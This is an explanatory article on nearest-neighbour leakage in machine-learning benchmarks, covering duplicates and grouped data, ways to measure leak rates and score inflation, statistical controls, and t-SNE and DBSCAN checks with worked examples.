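# Nearest-neighbour leakage in machine-learning benchmarks

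## What a held-out test set is for and how a close training example undermines it

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare models. The comparison is meaningful only if the problems are new to the models. Nearest-neighbour leakage breaks this condition because the training data contain an item so close to a test problem that the model can copy the correct answer instead of predicting it. This raises the model's score without making it better at the task.

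### Training sets, test sets and the score

Most of the benchmarks discussed here concern supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with their correct answers, called labels. A label might be "spam" for an e-mail, "cat" for a photograph, or "malignant" for a scan. The program uses many such pairs to build a model, a rule that takes an unlabelled item and outputs a label. A model that chooses among a fixed list of classes is called a classifier.

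A model can be perfect on the examples it learned from and poor on everything else, so researchers hold back some of their labelled data. They fit the model on the training set and score it on the test set. They usually shuffle the data and then split it, often putting 80 per cent in the training set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this practice as "one simple trick" in which model builders may do anything they like with the training set and the results are ranked on the test set. *Datasets*, a lesson in Google's beginners' course on machine learning, recommends a separate validation set for choosing between versions of a model, because a test set becomes less reliable when researchers use it repeatedly.

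A test set provides an estimate of a model's expected loss on new cases, which nobody can compute directly. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write this loss as R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], where X is an item from the population the model will meet in use, Y is its true label, f(X) is the model's answer, and L is the penalty for a mistake. The average of L over the test items estimates R(f). If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the chance of an error on a new case, and test accuracy is one minus the average of L. The estimate is sound if the model learned nothing from the test items and those items behave like fresh draws from the population.

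Random splitting gives the training and test sets roughly the same mixture of cases, but it doesn't account for items that come in related groups, as they do in much real data. Baygin and colleagues take the example of 600 segments of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with 20 segments from each of 30 people. If segments from one person correlate at 0.6, a standard approximation gives an effective sample size for learning about new people of 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 48.

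### Copying the label of the closest item

Researchers commonly measure how close two items are by first converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers produced so that similar items get similar lists. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, begins with a simple kind that represents a word by how often certain other words occur near it in Wikipedia. Modern embeddings come from trained neural networks instead. They typically contain between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none with a clear meaning of its own, but the arithmetic on them is the same.

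That arithmetic is usually cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when each is treated as an arrow from the origin:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| × |w|)

where |v|, the length of v, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the lengths stops a common word from looking similar to everything merely because its counts are large.

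Suppose a training set contains three words, each labelled "food" or "computing", and the test item is the word "information". The counts come from Jurafsky and Martin.

| Word | Near "pie" | Near "data" | Near "computer" | Label | Cosine with "information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 | food | 0.018 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 | food | 0.001 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 | computing | 0.996 |
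| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 | to predict | – |

A nearest-neighbour classifier memorises every training example with its label, then gives each test example the label of the most similar training example. The nearest neighbour of "information", for instance, is "digital", which is labelled "computing", so the classifier predicts "computing". *Lecture 2* of a Stanford computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) presents this method as the simplest possible image classifier.

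This is legitimate, because "digital" and "information" are different words and getting from one to the other takes a small amount of real generalisation. But Li and colleagues also point out that a classifier that uses only the single closest item is always perfect on its own training data, because each training item's nearest neighbour is itself, with its label attached. Similarly, if the training set contains a copy of a test item with the right label, the classifier will always label that test item correctly.

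Closeness also depends on how the examples are represented. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered versions, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same pixel-by-pixel distance from the original, though a person would call the shifted one the same picture. Any search for close training examples has the same weakness as the measure it uses.

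### One badger, three photographs

Ecologists record wildlife with motion-triggered cameras called camera traps. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) trained a classifier of British species on these images. He explains that splitting them at random is unsafe because one passing animal triggers a burst of nearly identical frames seconds apart, and a fixed camera photographs the same background for months or years.

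Suppose a badger triggers three frames, and a researcher assigns each image in the archive to training with probability 0.8 and to test with probability 0.2. If one frame lands in the test set, the chance that the other two do too is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of cases, the training set contains at least one picture of the same badger on the same night, labelled "badger". With bursts of five frames, this rises to 99.8 per cent.

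The nearest-neighbour classifier finds the companion frame in the training set, copies its label and is marked correct. It would be marked correct even if the animal were too dark to make out, or if the label were an arbitrary code number for that burst. A neural network can do much the same thing less visibly, by memorising a particular tree stump. In a new wood there is no companion frame to copy from, so the test gives no information about how well the model will do there.

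Repeating the experiment with another shuffle does not expose the problem, because every shuffle scatters the bursts again. Baygin and colleagues warn that repeated splits can produce reassuringly similar scores that still measure the wrong thing.

### Three routes from a training label to a test item

An **exact copy** is a test item that also appears, value for value, in the training set. The cause is usually careless handling of a database. In a hypothetical example from Google's lesson, a spam filter reaches 99 per cent precision on both training and test e-mails because nobody removed repeated messages before the split. Copies can also occur across collections assembled by different people. Fergus found byte-for-byte copies of training images in a citizen-science archive meant to serve as an outside test.

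Exact copies are easy to find by hashing, which turns each file into a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of the UCR archive of time-series datasets, hashes every series after replacing missing values with one fixed marker, so that missing values cannot hide a match. The audit also checks whether copies of one series carry different labels, because a copied label raises the score only when the benchmark counts that label as correct.

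A **near-duplicate** is a training item that copies a test item apart from trivial changes. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page from the documentation of a toolkit for checking datasets, lists cropping, rescaling, recompression, rotation and a shift in brightness. Researchers sometimes create near-duplicates themselves by adding altered versions of their images to a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Changing a single pixel gives a file a different fingerprint, so finding near-duplicates requires a similarity measure and a threshold that somebody has to choose.

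Choosing a rule for linking images can be fiddly. Fergus's rule links two images if their embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.92. It also links them if the cosine is at least 0.80 and their perceptual hashes, 64-bit fingerprints of the pattern of light and dark, differ in at most two bits. Without the 0.80 minimum, murky night shots and over-exposed frames would match on their hashes and chain unrelated pictures together.

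A test item's label can leak through a different training item from the same group, meaning a set of items from one source, such as a patient, a scene or a protein family, that tend to share a label. Two EEG recordings of one person are different data, so a duplicate search may not flag them, but the person's diagnosis is the same in both. According to Baygin and colleagues, a model can pick up stable anatomy, electrical contact at the electrodes, habits of movement and quirks of the recording device. It can then recognise the person and return the diagnosis it saw in training, without learning anything about the disease that would apply to other people. This kind of leakage requires a shared label as well as a recognisable source, because recognising a patient is of little use if that patient's scans have different labels.

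When test examples are copies of training examples, Google advises deleting them from the test set. Grouped examples need a grouped split, which puts each group entirely in training or entirely in test, and this requires knowing what the groups are. Fergus could get usable capture identifiers from file names for only 38 per cent of the archive, so the image comparison was needed for the rest.

These categories overlap. The badger's three frames are near-duplicates and also members of one group, and DataEval describes near-duplication and group membership as the same phenomenon seen at the level of the individual item or of its source. Semantic duplicates, such as a completely reworded exam question, have the same content as the test item but may have little surface resemblance to it.

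### Where this sits among kinds of leakage

Nearest-neighbour leakage is one kind of data leakage. Kaufman and colleagues gave the formative account of data leakage in 2012. According to *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), they defined it as giving a model information about the answer that it could not properly have when it makes a real prediction. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes their main division as one between illegitimate features and illegitimate training examples. A close training example belongs to the second group.

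The finer classification of leakage now in common use comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, which defines eight types based on a survey. They collected 22 papers that reported errors across 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and found leakage in every field. Because they looked for documented failures, the count is a lower bound on the number of affected papers and doesn't give a rate for science in general.

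| Type | What goes wrong | Can a close training item supply the label? |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 No test set | Researchers score the model on its training data | Yes, every item is its own copy |
| L1.2 Preprocessing on all data | Averages, filled-in values or resampling draw on test items | Usually not |
| L1.3 Feature selection on all data | Test labels influence the choice of input columns | No |
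| L1.4 Duplicates | The same item sits on both sides | Yes |
| L2 Illegitimate features | An input column gives the outcome away | No |
| L3.1 Temporal leakage | Training data come from after the test data | Only incidentally |
| L3.2 Non-independence | Training and test items share a person or other unit | Yes, if the unit shares a label |
| L3.3 Sampling bias | Test items misrepresent the population of interest | No |

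Exact copies fall under L1.4 and shared groups under L3.2. Kapoor and Narayanan describe L1.4 only as the same data appearing twice. DataEval extends it to near-duplicates and semantic duplicates, which seems right, since a model can learn a test photograph's label from a recompressed copy in the training set as easily as from an exact one.

Preprocessing leakage works differently from nearest-neighbour leakage. If a researcher rescales every column by an average over all rows, including test rows, only a summary of many items crosses the split, and no single training item reveals a test item's answer. An illegitimate feature is part of the test item itself. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicts hypertension from data that include the patient's use of drugs against hypertension. The drug column would still reveal the answer if every similar patient were removed from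 the training set. Oversampling, which repeats examples of a rare class to balance a dataset, is a form of preprocessing that can also cause nearest-neighbour leakage, because oversampling before the split puts copies of the same examples in both the training and test sets.

A close neighbour in the training set is sometimes acceptable. Kapoor and Narayanan exempt shared units when the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence, and Baygin and colleagues likewise define leakage by the intended use. For example, a device that learns its owner's movements can fairly be tested on that owner's later movements. Google's rule is stricter and allows no duplicates, though a working spam filter does receive the same message many times. The looser view has some merit for a deployed filter, but the strict rule is safer for a published benchmark, because readers take the score as evidence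 of how the model handles messages it was not trained on.

For any given benchmark, it matters both how often a model can copy the label and how much copying changes the score, because the same leak can inflate two models' scores by different amounts. Suppose a tenth of the test items have a copy in the training set and a model gets all of those right. If it gets 80 per cent of the remaining items right, it scores 82 per cent overall, an inflation of two points. A model that gets only 50 per cent of the remaining items right scores 55 per cent, an inflation of five points.

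## How nearest-neighbour leakage is measured

To measure nearest-neighbour leakage, an auditor chooses a way to represent the items, finds the closest training item to each test item, sets a similarity threshold, inspects some of the matched pairs by hand, and counts the leaked test items. Every step involves a choice that can change the result, so two careful audits of the same benchmark may report different leak rates.

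### Choosing a representation

The crudest representation is a file hash. It misses a copied recording that has been saved again, because saving changes the bytes even if the sound stays the same.

Wu (2027), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, audited four public collections of infant cries, in which each clip is labelled with a caregiver's guess at what the baby needed. Matching file hashes and file names exposed 1,247 copied clips, and removing them left 1,496. Wu then looked for copies shared between the training and test sets of the same collection. File hashes found none, but an acoustic fingerprint, which summarises the sound instead of the file, found 42 suspicious pairs in one collection. Lining up the waveforms showed that 13 of these were the same recording exported twice. Another collection had five pairs of clips cut from one long recording of laughter,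 starting a second or two apart. Wu had already used a grouped split, but the groups came from file names and other metadata, which did not link these clips.

Embeddings can still match images after such changes, though each kind handles some changes poorly. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, compared three image encoders, networks that turn pictures into embeddings. They altered 5,000 photographs from a collection of 31,783 by cropping, rotating, recolouring, blurring or shrinking them, then checked whether the nearest item in the full collection was the original. All three encoders matched every unaltered photograph. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, did well on cropping, mirroring and resizing. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, did best on colour changes but worse on cropping and rotation. Ramos and colleagues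 saw cropping and rotation most often when images moved between datasets, and they chose CLIP.

A simpler measure can work better when all the items look alike. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited collections of brain scans, where a perceptual hash was useless because it flagged most of a dataset that had no duplicates. They shrank each scan to 64 by 64 grey pixels, subtracted the average brightness and scaled the resulting list of values to length one. The dot product of two of these lists is their normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for identical pictures. Changing the brightness or contrast does not affect it, but a real difference in anatomy lowers it.

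### Finding the nearest training item

An exact search compares every test item with every training item. For Vangala and colleagues' main collection, that meant comparing 1,600 test scans with 5,600 training scans, or about nine million pairs, which a computer can do in one matrix multiplication.

For the largest collections this takes too long, so auditors use approximate search, which indexes the training embeddings and examines only the promising parts of the index. This can miss neighbours. Ramos and colleagues found that a single index over LAION, a collection of about 407 million web images, retrieved poorly, so they built a separate index for each million images. *Refnd* (2026), which presents a tool for splitting biological data into dissimilar training and test sets, reports a similar problem with peptides (short protein chains). A few test peptides still had training neighbours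 above the similarity limit, which the paper attributes to the approximate search.

If the search misses a neighbour, the measured leak rate is too low, and the error can't be seen from the count alone. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) used loose similarity rules to cut about 4.69 million pairs of scans to 33,432 candidates for closer study. The paper acknowledges that nobody measured how many true duplicates those rules missed. The obvious way to check is to plant altered copies and count how many the search finds, which is in effect what Ramos and colleagues did with their photographs.

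The search should also cover the training set alone. Renumics' *Detect leakage with Annoy*, a tutorial with working code, looks up each image's single nearest neighbour in the pooled dataset and flags the pair if they are close and lie in different splits. This misses a test image that has a copy in the training set and a slightly closer copy in the test set, because the code retrieves only the closer one.

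### Setting a threshold and looking at the pairs

Ramos and colleagues set the similarity threshold above which two photographs count as copies by counting errors on photographs for which they knew the right answer. At a cosine of 0.98 they caught every unaltered copy with no false alarms, but only 8 per cent of the altered copies. At 0.95 they caught 16 per cent of the altered copies, with at most about two false alarms per ten million comparisons. Some of their alterations, such as inverted colours, are harsher than what usually happens to a photograph online, so the 0.95 threshold probably catches more than 16 per cent of altered copies there. Even so, leak rates based on these thresholds are lower bounds.

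In *Scoring, Not Learning*, Leis and Ma (2026) examined the effect of loosening the rule for linking near-duplicate images. Among 165,769 web images of cheese, they linked two images when both of their 64-bit perceptual hashes agreed to within two bits. In 400 sampled links that file hashes had missed, the median pixel correlation was 0.9996, so nearly all of these links joined copies of the same photograph. The extra pairs linked by a four-bit rule had a median correlation of 0.63, so many were probably different pictures. At six bits, chains of links increased the largest group from 131 images to 617.

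Checks like these matter because a flagged pair may not be a true near-duplicate. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), perceptual hashing flagged 8,922 pairs. Their median pixel correlation was 0.978, but one pair in twenty fell below 0.705, and many of the weaker matches were different slices of a brain. A pixel-level check confirmed that 569 of the 1,600 test images (35.6 per cent) had a near-duplicate in the training set. When time is short, it is most useful to check the pairs just above and just below the threshold, since they show whether it is set correctly.

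### Counting

Write m(x) for the similarity between a test item x and its nearest training neighbour, and n for the number of test items. An audit can then report three figures:

L(t) = (test items with m(x) ≥ t) / n

R = (test items whose nearest neighbour carries the correct label) / n

J(t) = (test items that meet both conditions) / n

L(t) is the leak rate at threshold t, and R is the label recovery rate, which does not depend on a threshold. J(t) is the share of test items that a model could answer correctly by copying the label of a close neighbour, so it cannot exceed L(t) or R.

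When the groups are known, the leak rate can be measured as the share of test items with a group mate in the training set. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) computed this rate for photographs of computer hardware, treating near-duplicate images as a group. The rate was 0 for its grouped split and would have been 0.75 for a random split. Single-cell researchers call this rate exposure. They separately measure retrievability, the share of exposed items whose nearest neighbour is a group mate.

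The following figures are invented and describe a benchmark with 1,000 test items.

| Test items | Number | Nearest label correct | Model correct | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 300 | 285 | 294 | 98% |
| Clean | 700 | 465 | 606 | 86.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 900 | 90% |

Here L is 30 per cent, R is 75 per cent and J is 28.5 per cent. Of the 750 recovered labels, 465 came from neighbours too distant to count as copies, so R alone overstates how much of the test a model could answer by copying.

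L can also mislead because a leaked label may be wrong. Before removing duplicates, Wu found 349 groups of identical audio whose labels differed between collections. In 292 of them, the labels disagreed on whether the baby was hungry. Some of these conflicts may come from careless repackaging rather than a second opinion about the cry. A model that copied such a label from one collection would be marked wrong in another.

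### Sweeping the threshold

An audit should report the leak rate at several thresholds, since any single one is open to argument. In Vangala and colleagues' main collection, 460 of the 1,600 test scans had a training neighbour at a correlation of 0.98 or more, and 432 had one at 0.995 or more. The count changes little because most of the flagged scans are true copies with correlations very close to 1. A histogram of m(x) for this collection has a separate peak near 1.

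Wu's comparison between two of the cry collections gave a different result. Using embeddings from an audio encoder, Wu counted 1,592 pairs of clips with a cosine above 0.95, 157 above 0.98 and 15 above 0.99. The count falls about tenfold at each step, so the number of "duplicates" depends mostly on the threshold the auditor chooses. The 15 closest pairs are the safest to call duplicates, because each clip matched exactly one other and a second encoder also placed them close together.

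Near-duplicates may also be a normal result of how the data were measured. *bioLeak* (2026) describes a leakage-checking package for gene-expression and similar data. The package searches for pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995. The paper advises readers to judge the number of pairs found against the variation they would expect from running the same laboratory test twice.

### From leak rate to inflation

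Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy on leaked items and the accuracy on clean items, weighted by how many there are of each:

A = L × A_leaked + (1 − L) × A_clean

Subtracting A_clean from both sides gives the inflation:

A − A_clean = L × (A_leaked − A_clean)

In the invented benchmark, the model scores 90 per cent overall and 98 per cent on the 300 leaked items. It gets 900 items right, including 294 leaked ones, so it gets 606 of the 700 clean items right, or 86.6 per cent. The inflation is 90 − 86.6 = 3.4 points, which matches the result from the identity, 0.3 × (98 − 86.6) = 3.4. A reader without the clean accuracy can get the same answer from L / (1 − L) × (A_leaked − A), which here is 0.3 / 0.7 × 8 = 3.4.

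When Leis and Ma split each folder of their cheese images at random by file name, 60.5 per cent of test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. Their model scored 43.8 per cent on those images and 28.7 per cent on the others. The inflation is the duplicated share times the difference in scores, 0.605 × 15.1, or about 9.1 points. The reported score would therefore have been roughly 37.8 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent on clean images. One likely reason the model got fewer than half of the duplicated images right is that the same photograph often appears under several cheese names, so the training copy may have a different label from the test image.

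Accuracy on leaked items cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the inflation cannot exceed L × (100 − A_clean). In the earlier example, where a tenth of the items leaked, the model with a clean accuracy of 50 per cent gained the maximum five points. A model with a clean accuracy of 95 per cent could have gained at most half a point. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* reports the same effect for another kind of leak, in which test labels influence how the model encodes categories. On one dataset, that leak added 9.79 points of AUC, a ranking score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but it added practically nothing on another where the clean AUC was already close to 100. A small inflation on a nearly solved benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark is clean.

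The identity is exact for accuracy and any other score that is a plain average over test items. It is not exact for AUC or for macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses in each class and then averages over the classes.

### Are the leaked items just easier?

The identity is only arithmetic, and it has a serious weakness as a measure of copying. The gap between leaked and clean accuracy could arise without copying if the leaked items are easier, which is quite plausible because a photograph that people repost many times is likely to be clear and typical.

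To see how much this matters, suppose somebody retrains the model without the leaked items' neighbours, and let A′_leaked be the new model's accuracy on the leaked items. The gap then splits in two:

A_leaked − A_clean = (A_leaked − A′_leaked) + (A′_leaked − A_clean)

The first bracket is the neighbours' contribution, and the second is the difference in difficulty. If the retrained model in the invented example still gets 95 per cent of the 300 leaked items right, the neighbours added 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points. The other 2.5 points of apparent inflation arose because the leaked items were easier.

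Removing leaked items from the test set and rescoring the same model cannot separate these two parts. Vangala and colleagues did this for nine networks and found that balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, rose by 0.9 points on average. The weakest network's rose from 58.9 to 62.2 per cent. Taken literally, the leak had lowered the scores. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the leaked scans may be harder than the rest, that the networks may not have memorised individual scans, or that other shortcuts may have made the task so easy that memorising added nothing.

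Vangala and colleagues tested two models that had not trained on any of these scans, so any gap between leaked and clean scans would have to reflect difficulty. A model built for biomedical images did 3.5 points better on the leaked scans, and a general-purpose one did 10.1 points worse. Because the two results disagreed, the researchers discarded the comparison.

Ramos and colleagues used a different control, a random subset of the same size as the leaked one. This tests whether the high score could come from luck in a small sample, but not whether the leaked images are easier.

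### Removing the neighbours and retraining

The cleaner experiment holds the test set fixed and changes the training set. Lobandi and colleagues first trained on a set with no near-duplicates of the test images, then put the near-duplicates back and retrained. This raised the leak rate from 0 to 0.37. Because the test images were the same in both runs, their difficulty could not explain a change in the score.

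The result depended on the source of the test labels. With labels from human annotators, accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points, which is within the noise. With labels from the AI model that had also labelled the training images, it rose by 3.0 points. If the whole gain came from the 37 per cent of images with a near-duplicate, accuracy on those images rose by about 8 points. Lobandi and colleagues explain that a network that memorises a training photograph reproduces its machine-made label, right or wrong. If the same model also labelled the test images, the copied mistakes can count as correct.

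Removing items before retraining also leaves the model with less to learn from, which can itself lower the score. Wu removed all 312 clips involved in suspicious pairs between two cry collections. One encoder's macro-F1 within the smaller collection then fell from 0.571 to 0.442, and Wu attributes part of the decline in such scores to the smaller training set. A sensible control is to remove the same number of training items at random and measure the drop. This confounder was less of a concern for Lobandi and colleagues, because the 10,955 images they withheld were a small fraction of their data.

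Test-side removal remains useful because it takes little compute, and it may be the only option for a model that outsiders cannot retrain. Ramos and colleagues recommend cleaning the training set where possible and the test set otherwise. But small test sets make the result noisy. When Wu dropped 65 suspect test clips, the score changes ranged from −0.072 to +0.015, and the largest fall came from removing eight clips.

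### High label recovery without a leak

The main objection to the label recovery rate is that it can be high even on a benchmark with no leakage. Items of one class tend to resemble each other, so the nearest training item will often have the right label even when the two items are otherwise unrelated, as in the "digital" and "information" example.

A theorem that Cover and Hart published in 1967 makes the objection precise. Let R* be the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the problem. It is above zero when the same item could genuinely carry either label. Lecture notes from Ohio State University state the result for two classes: as the training set grows without limit, the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier approaches a value R_NN with

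R* ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

With enough data, the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier is at most twice the lowest possible. Davenport and Romberg (2017) derive the factor of two as follows. Suppose an item at position x belongs to class 1 with probability p and to class 0 with probability 1 − p. With enough data, its nearest neighbour sits almost exactly at x, so the neighbour's label is a second independent draw with the same probabilities. The classifier errs when the two labels disagree, which happens with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). The best possible classifier picks the likelier class and errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than twice that minimum, averaging over all x gives the bound.

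Cover and Hart's proof required conditions on the data, such as p varying smoothly with x. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the inequality holds without them.

If the best possible classifier makes 5 per cent errors, nearest-neighbour error approaches 9.5 per cent or less as the dataset grows, so the label recovery rate approaches at least 90.5 per cent even with no duplicates. A label recovery rate of 90 per cent is therefore not by itself a sign of leakage. However, the theorem covers only the limit, not how quickly a real dataset approaches it. With a few thousand items and hundreds of dimensions in each embedding, the nearest neighbour may still be far away.

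The proof can also help identify suspiciously high label recovery rates. The neighbour's label behaves like a label from a second, independent annotator. Two human annotators in Lobandi and colleagues' project chose the same class for only 74.0 per cent of the images that both had labelled. If annotators with that level of agreement had independently labelled an entire benchmark, a label recovery rate of 95 per cent would be hard to explain unless test items and their neighbours had been labelled together.

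### Controls

The simplest control is the chance level, which is easy to underestimate. If 90 per cent of items belong to one class and 10 per cent to another, a randomly chosen training item has the same label as a test item 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and always answering with the common class scores 90 per cent. A label recovery rate of 85 per cent would be unimpressive there, but striking with ten equal classes, where chance is 10 per cent.

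Some auditors also copy the label of the farthest training item, as in several text-classification studies. If the nearest item's label is correct far more often than the farthest item's, similarity helps predict the label. But this would be true of any benchmark whose classes cluster, so neither this control nor a comparison with chance resolves the Cover–Hart objection.

A dataset known to be clean is a better baseline, provided it resembles the one under audit. Vangala and colleagues ran their search on chest X-rays in which neither file hashes nor pixel comparison had found a duplicate. The typical test X-ray had a similarity of 0.900 to its closest training image, nearly the same as the 0.919 for brain scans, so a high typical similarity was weak evidence of leakage. Only the brain scans had an extra peak in similarity near 1, and the X-rays had a leak rate of zero at a threshold of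 0.98.

In the ordinary label-shuffling test, which *PRAISE* (2026) recommends to scientists who are reproducing published models, the researcher shuffles the training labels at random and retrains the model. The score should fall to chance, and a higher score suggests leakage or a mistake in the evaluation. This test cannot detect nearest-neighbour leakage, however, because the training copy of a test item also gets a random label, and a model that copies that label will score at chance.

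The version that works for groups shuffles labels between whole groups, so that all the items in a group still share a label but the label no longer means anything. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns "ill" or "healthy" to each of the 30 people who supplied the 600 EEG segments. No classifier could learn anything about illness from these labels. But if the segments are split at random and the nearest training segment comes from the same person 90 per cent of the time, copying its label will be right about 95 per cent of the time, because the label will also match by luck in about half of the remaining cases. Under a grouped split, the score should fall to about 50 per cent. A high score with shuffled labels can only come from recognising the group, because the shuffle has destroyed any real link between class and content. This control therefore answers the Cover–Hart objection, which the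 other controls don't.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the method to real recordings. With true labels, a classifier built on one pretrained EEG model separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUC of 0.836, where 0.5 is chance. Over 100 shuffles of the participants' labels, it averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.073, so its true score did not come from recognising individual participants. A classifier built on a second pretrained model had the harder task of separating two kinds of dementia. Its true score was 0.670, but its shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, and about one shuffle in ten scored at least as high as the true labels. Shuffling whole groups leaves far fewer labels to rearrange than shuffling items, so a benchmark with many items but few groups may give an inconclusive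 result.

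## What clustering and t-SNE plots show about contamination

Researchers often look for leakage by eye before they compute a leakage rate. They plot every item in a dataset as a dot on a two-dimensional map, where similar items should land close together, and look for places where training and test dots cluster together. A popular tool for this is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* for data with too many dimensions to plot directly.

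### How t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE first turns the distances between embeddings into probabilities. For an item i, every other item j gets the share

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j, the sum runs over all items k other than i, and σᵢ sets how fast the share falls with distance. If item i has three companions at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σᵢ is 1, their shares are 81, 18 and 1 per cent.

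The user doesn't choose σᵢ directly but sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each item should have:

Perp(i) = 2^H(i), where H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

The three shares above give a perplexity of about 1.7. Typical settings lie between 5 and 50, and the program searches for the σᵢ that gives each item the chosen value. An item in a dense knot therefore gets a small σᵢ and an isolated item gets a large one, which already hides some of the difference between them. The program then averages the two directions, with N the number of items on the map:

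pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2N

On the map itself, closeness follows a different curve, in which rᵢⱼ is the distance between two dots and the sum runs over all pairs:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + rₖₗ²)⁻¹

The map uses a different curve because two dimensions can't always preserve the distances in higher-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat map only three can. The q curve falls off slowly, so items that are moderately far apart in the data can sit much further apart on the map without spoiling the match.

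Finally, t-SNE moves the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between p and q:

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This penalty is asymmetric. If a pair has p = 0.1 but only q = 0.01 in the map, it adds 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, to C. Drawing a distant pair close together adds little, because it only uses up probability that other pairs could have had. So near-duplicates usually land close together, but quite different items may too.

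### Colouring by split, source and label

An auditor usually colours the same map in several ways. One way is to give training and test dots different colours. Some mixing of these colours is normal, since a random split scatters test dots among training dots everywhere. A tight, isolated knot containing both colours is suspicious. The three badger frames from the camera-trap example would form such a knot, perhaps with two training dots and one test dot.

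Colouring the dots by source helps to explain the knot. If all the dots in it come from one patient or one camera, the split has probably put items from one group in both the training and test sets. If they come from many sources, the items may simply be alike, as members of one class tend to be. Colouring by label shows whether copying a neighbour's label would raise the score, which is doubtful in a knot with conflicting labels like those Wu found among the infant cries.

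In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) say that two-dimensional maps can expose wrong labels, duplicated samples and batch effects, which are differences caused by when or where a laboratory processed its samples. They see the maps as a way to generate hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means. The main danger they acknowledge is that a visual impression can be wrong and still be hard to dismiss.

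### DBSCAN and the mixed-cluster share

A clustering algorithm groups points by a fixed rule, so the auditor does not have to pick out clusters by eye. *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) presented DBSCAN, which needs a radius, Eps, and a minimum count, MinPts. A point is a core point if at least MinPts points, including itself, lie within Eps of it. Starting from any core point, the algorithm collects everything within Eps, then everything within Eps of any core points it has just collected, until the cluster stops growing. A border point lies within Eps of a core point but has too few neighbours to extend the cluster. DBSCAN labels the remaining points as noise. The user does not have to specify the number of clusters, and clusters can have any shape.

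This allows a leakage measure at the level of clusters:

M = (test items in clusters that also contain a training item) / (all test items)

M can be higher or lower than the leak rate. With MinPts set to 2, any two items within Eps of each other join the same cluster, so every test item with a training neighbour that close counts towards M. M is therefore at least as high as the leak rate at that distance. Chains can make it higher. If test image A is close to test image B, and B is close to training image C, then A counts even when it looks nothing like C. With MinPts set to 4, an isolated pair of one test image and its training copy is labelled noise and doesn't count towards M.

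Eps matters even more. If it is so large that each cluster covers a whole class, M approaches 100 per cent on any random split, because the split rarely puts a whole cluster on one side and so nearly every test item shares a cluster with some training item. A high M is informative only if the clusters are tight enough that each contains only copies or items from a single source.

### Fifty-three clusters of river debris

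In 2025 a research team trained detectors to find floating debris in footage from fixed cameras on a riverbank. The 6,013 images came from continuous video, so a random split put nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. The team used DBSCAN on a t-SNE map to prevent this leakage.

The team described each image by features from a neural network, the positions of the objects in it and the time of recording. They reduced these descriptions with t-SNE and ran DBSCAN on the result, which produced 53 clusters with a DBCV score of 0.98. DBCV measures how dense clusters are and how well separated they are, with a maximum of 1. The team then randomly assigned whole clusters to training, validation and test sets in an 80/10/10 split.

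The smaller detector's mAP@50 fell from 0.949 to 0.633, and the larger's fell from 0.976 to 0.763. This measure penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the hand-drawn box by at least half. A revised version of the study gives even lower scores on the clustered split, 0.488 for the smaller detector and 0.536 for the larger.

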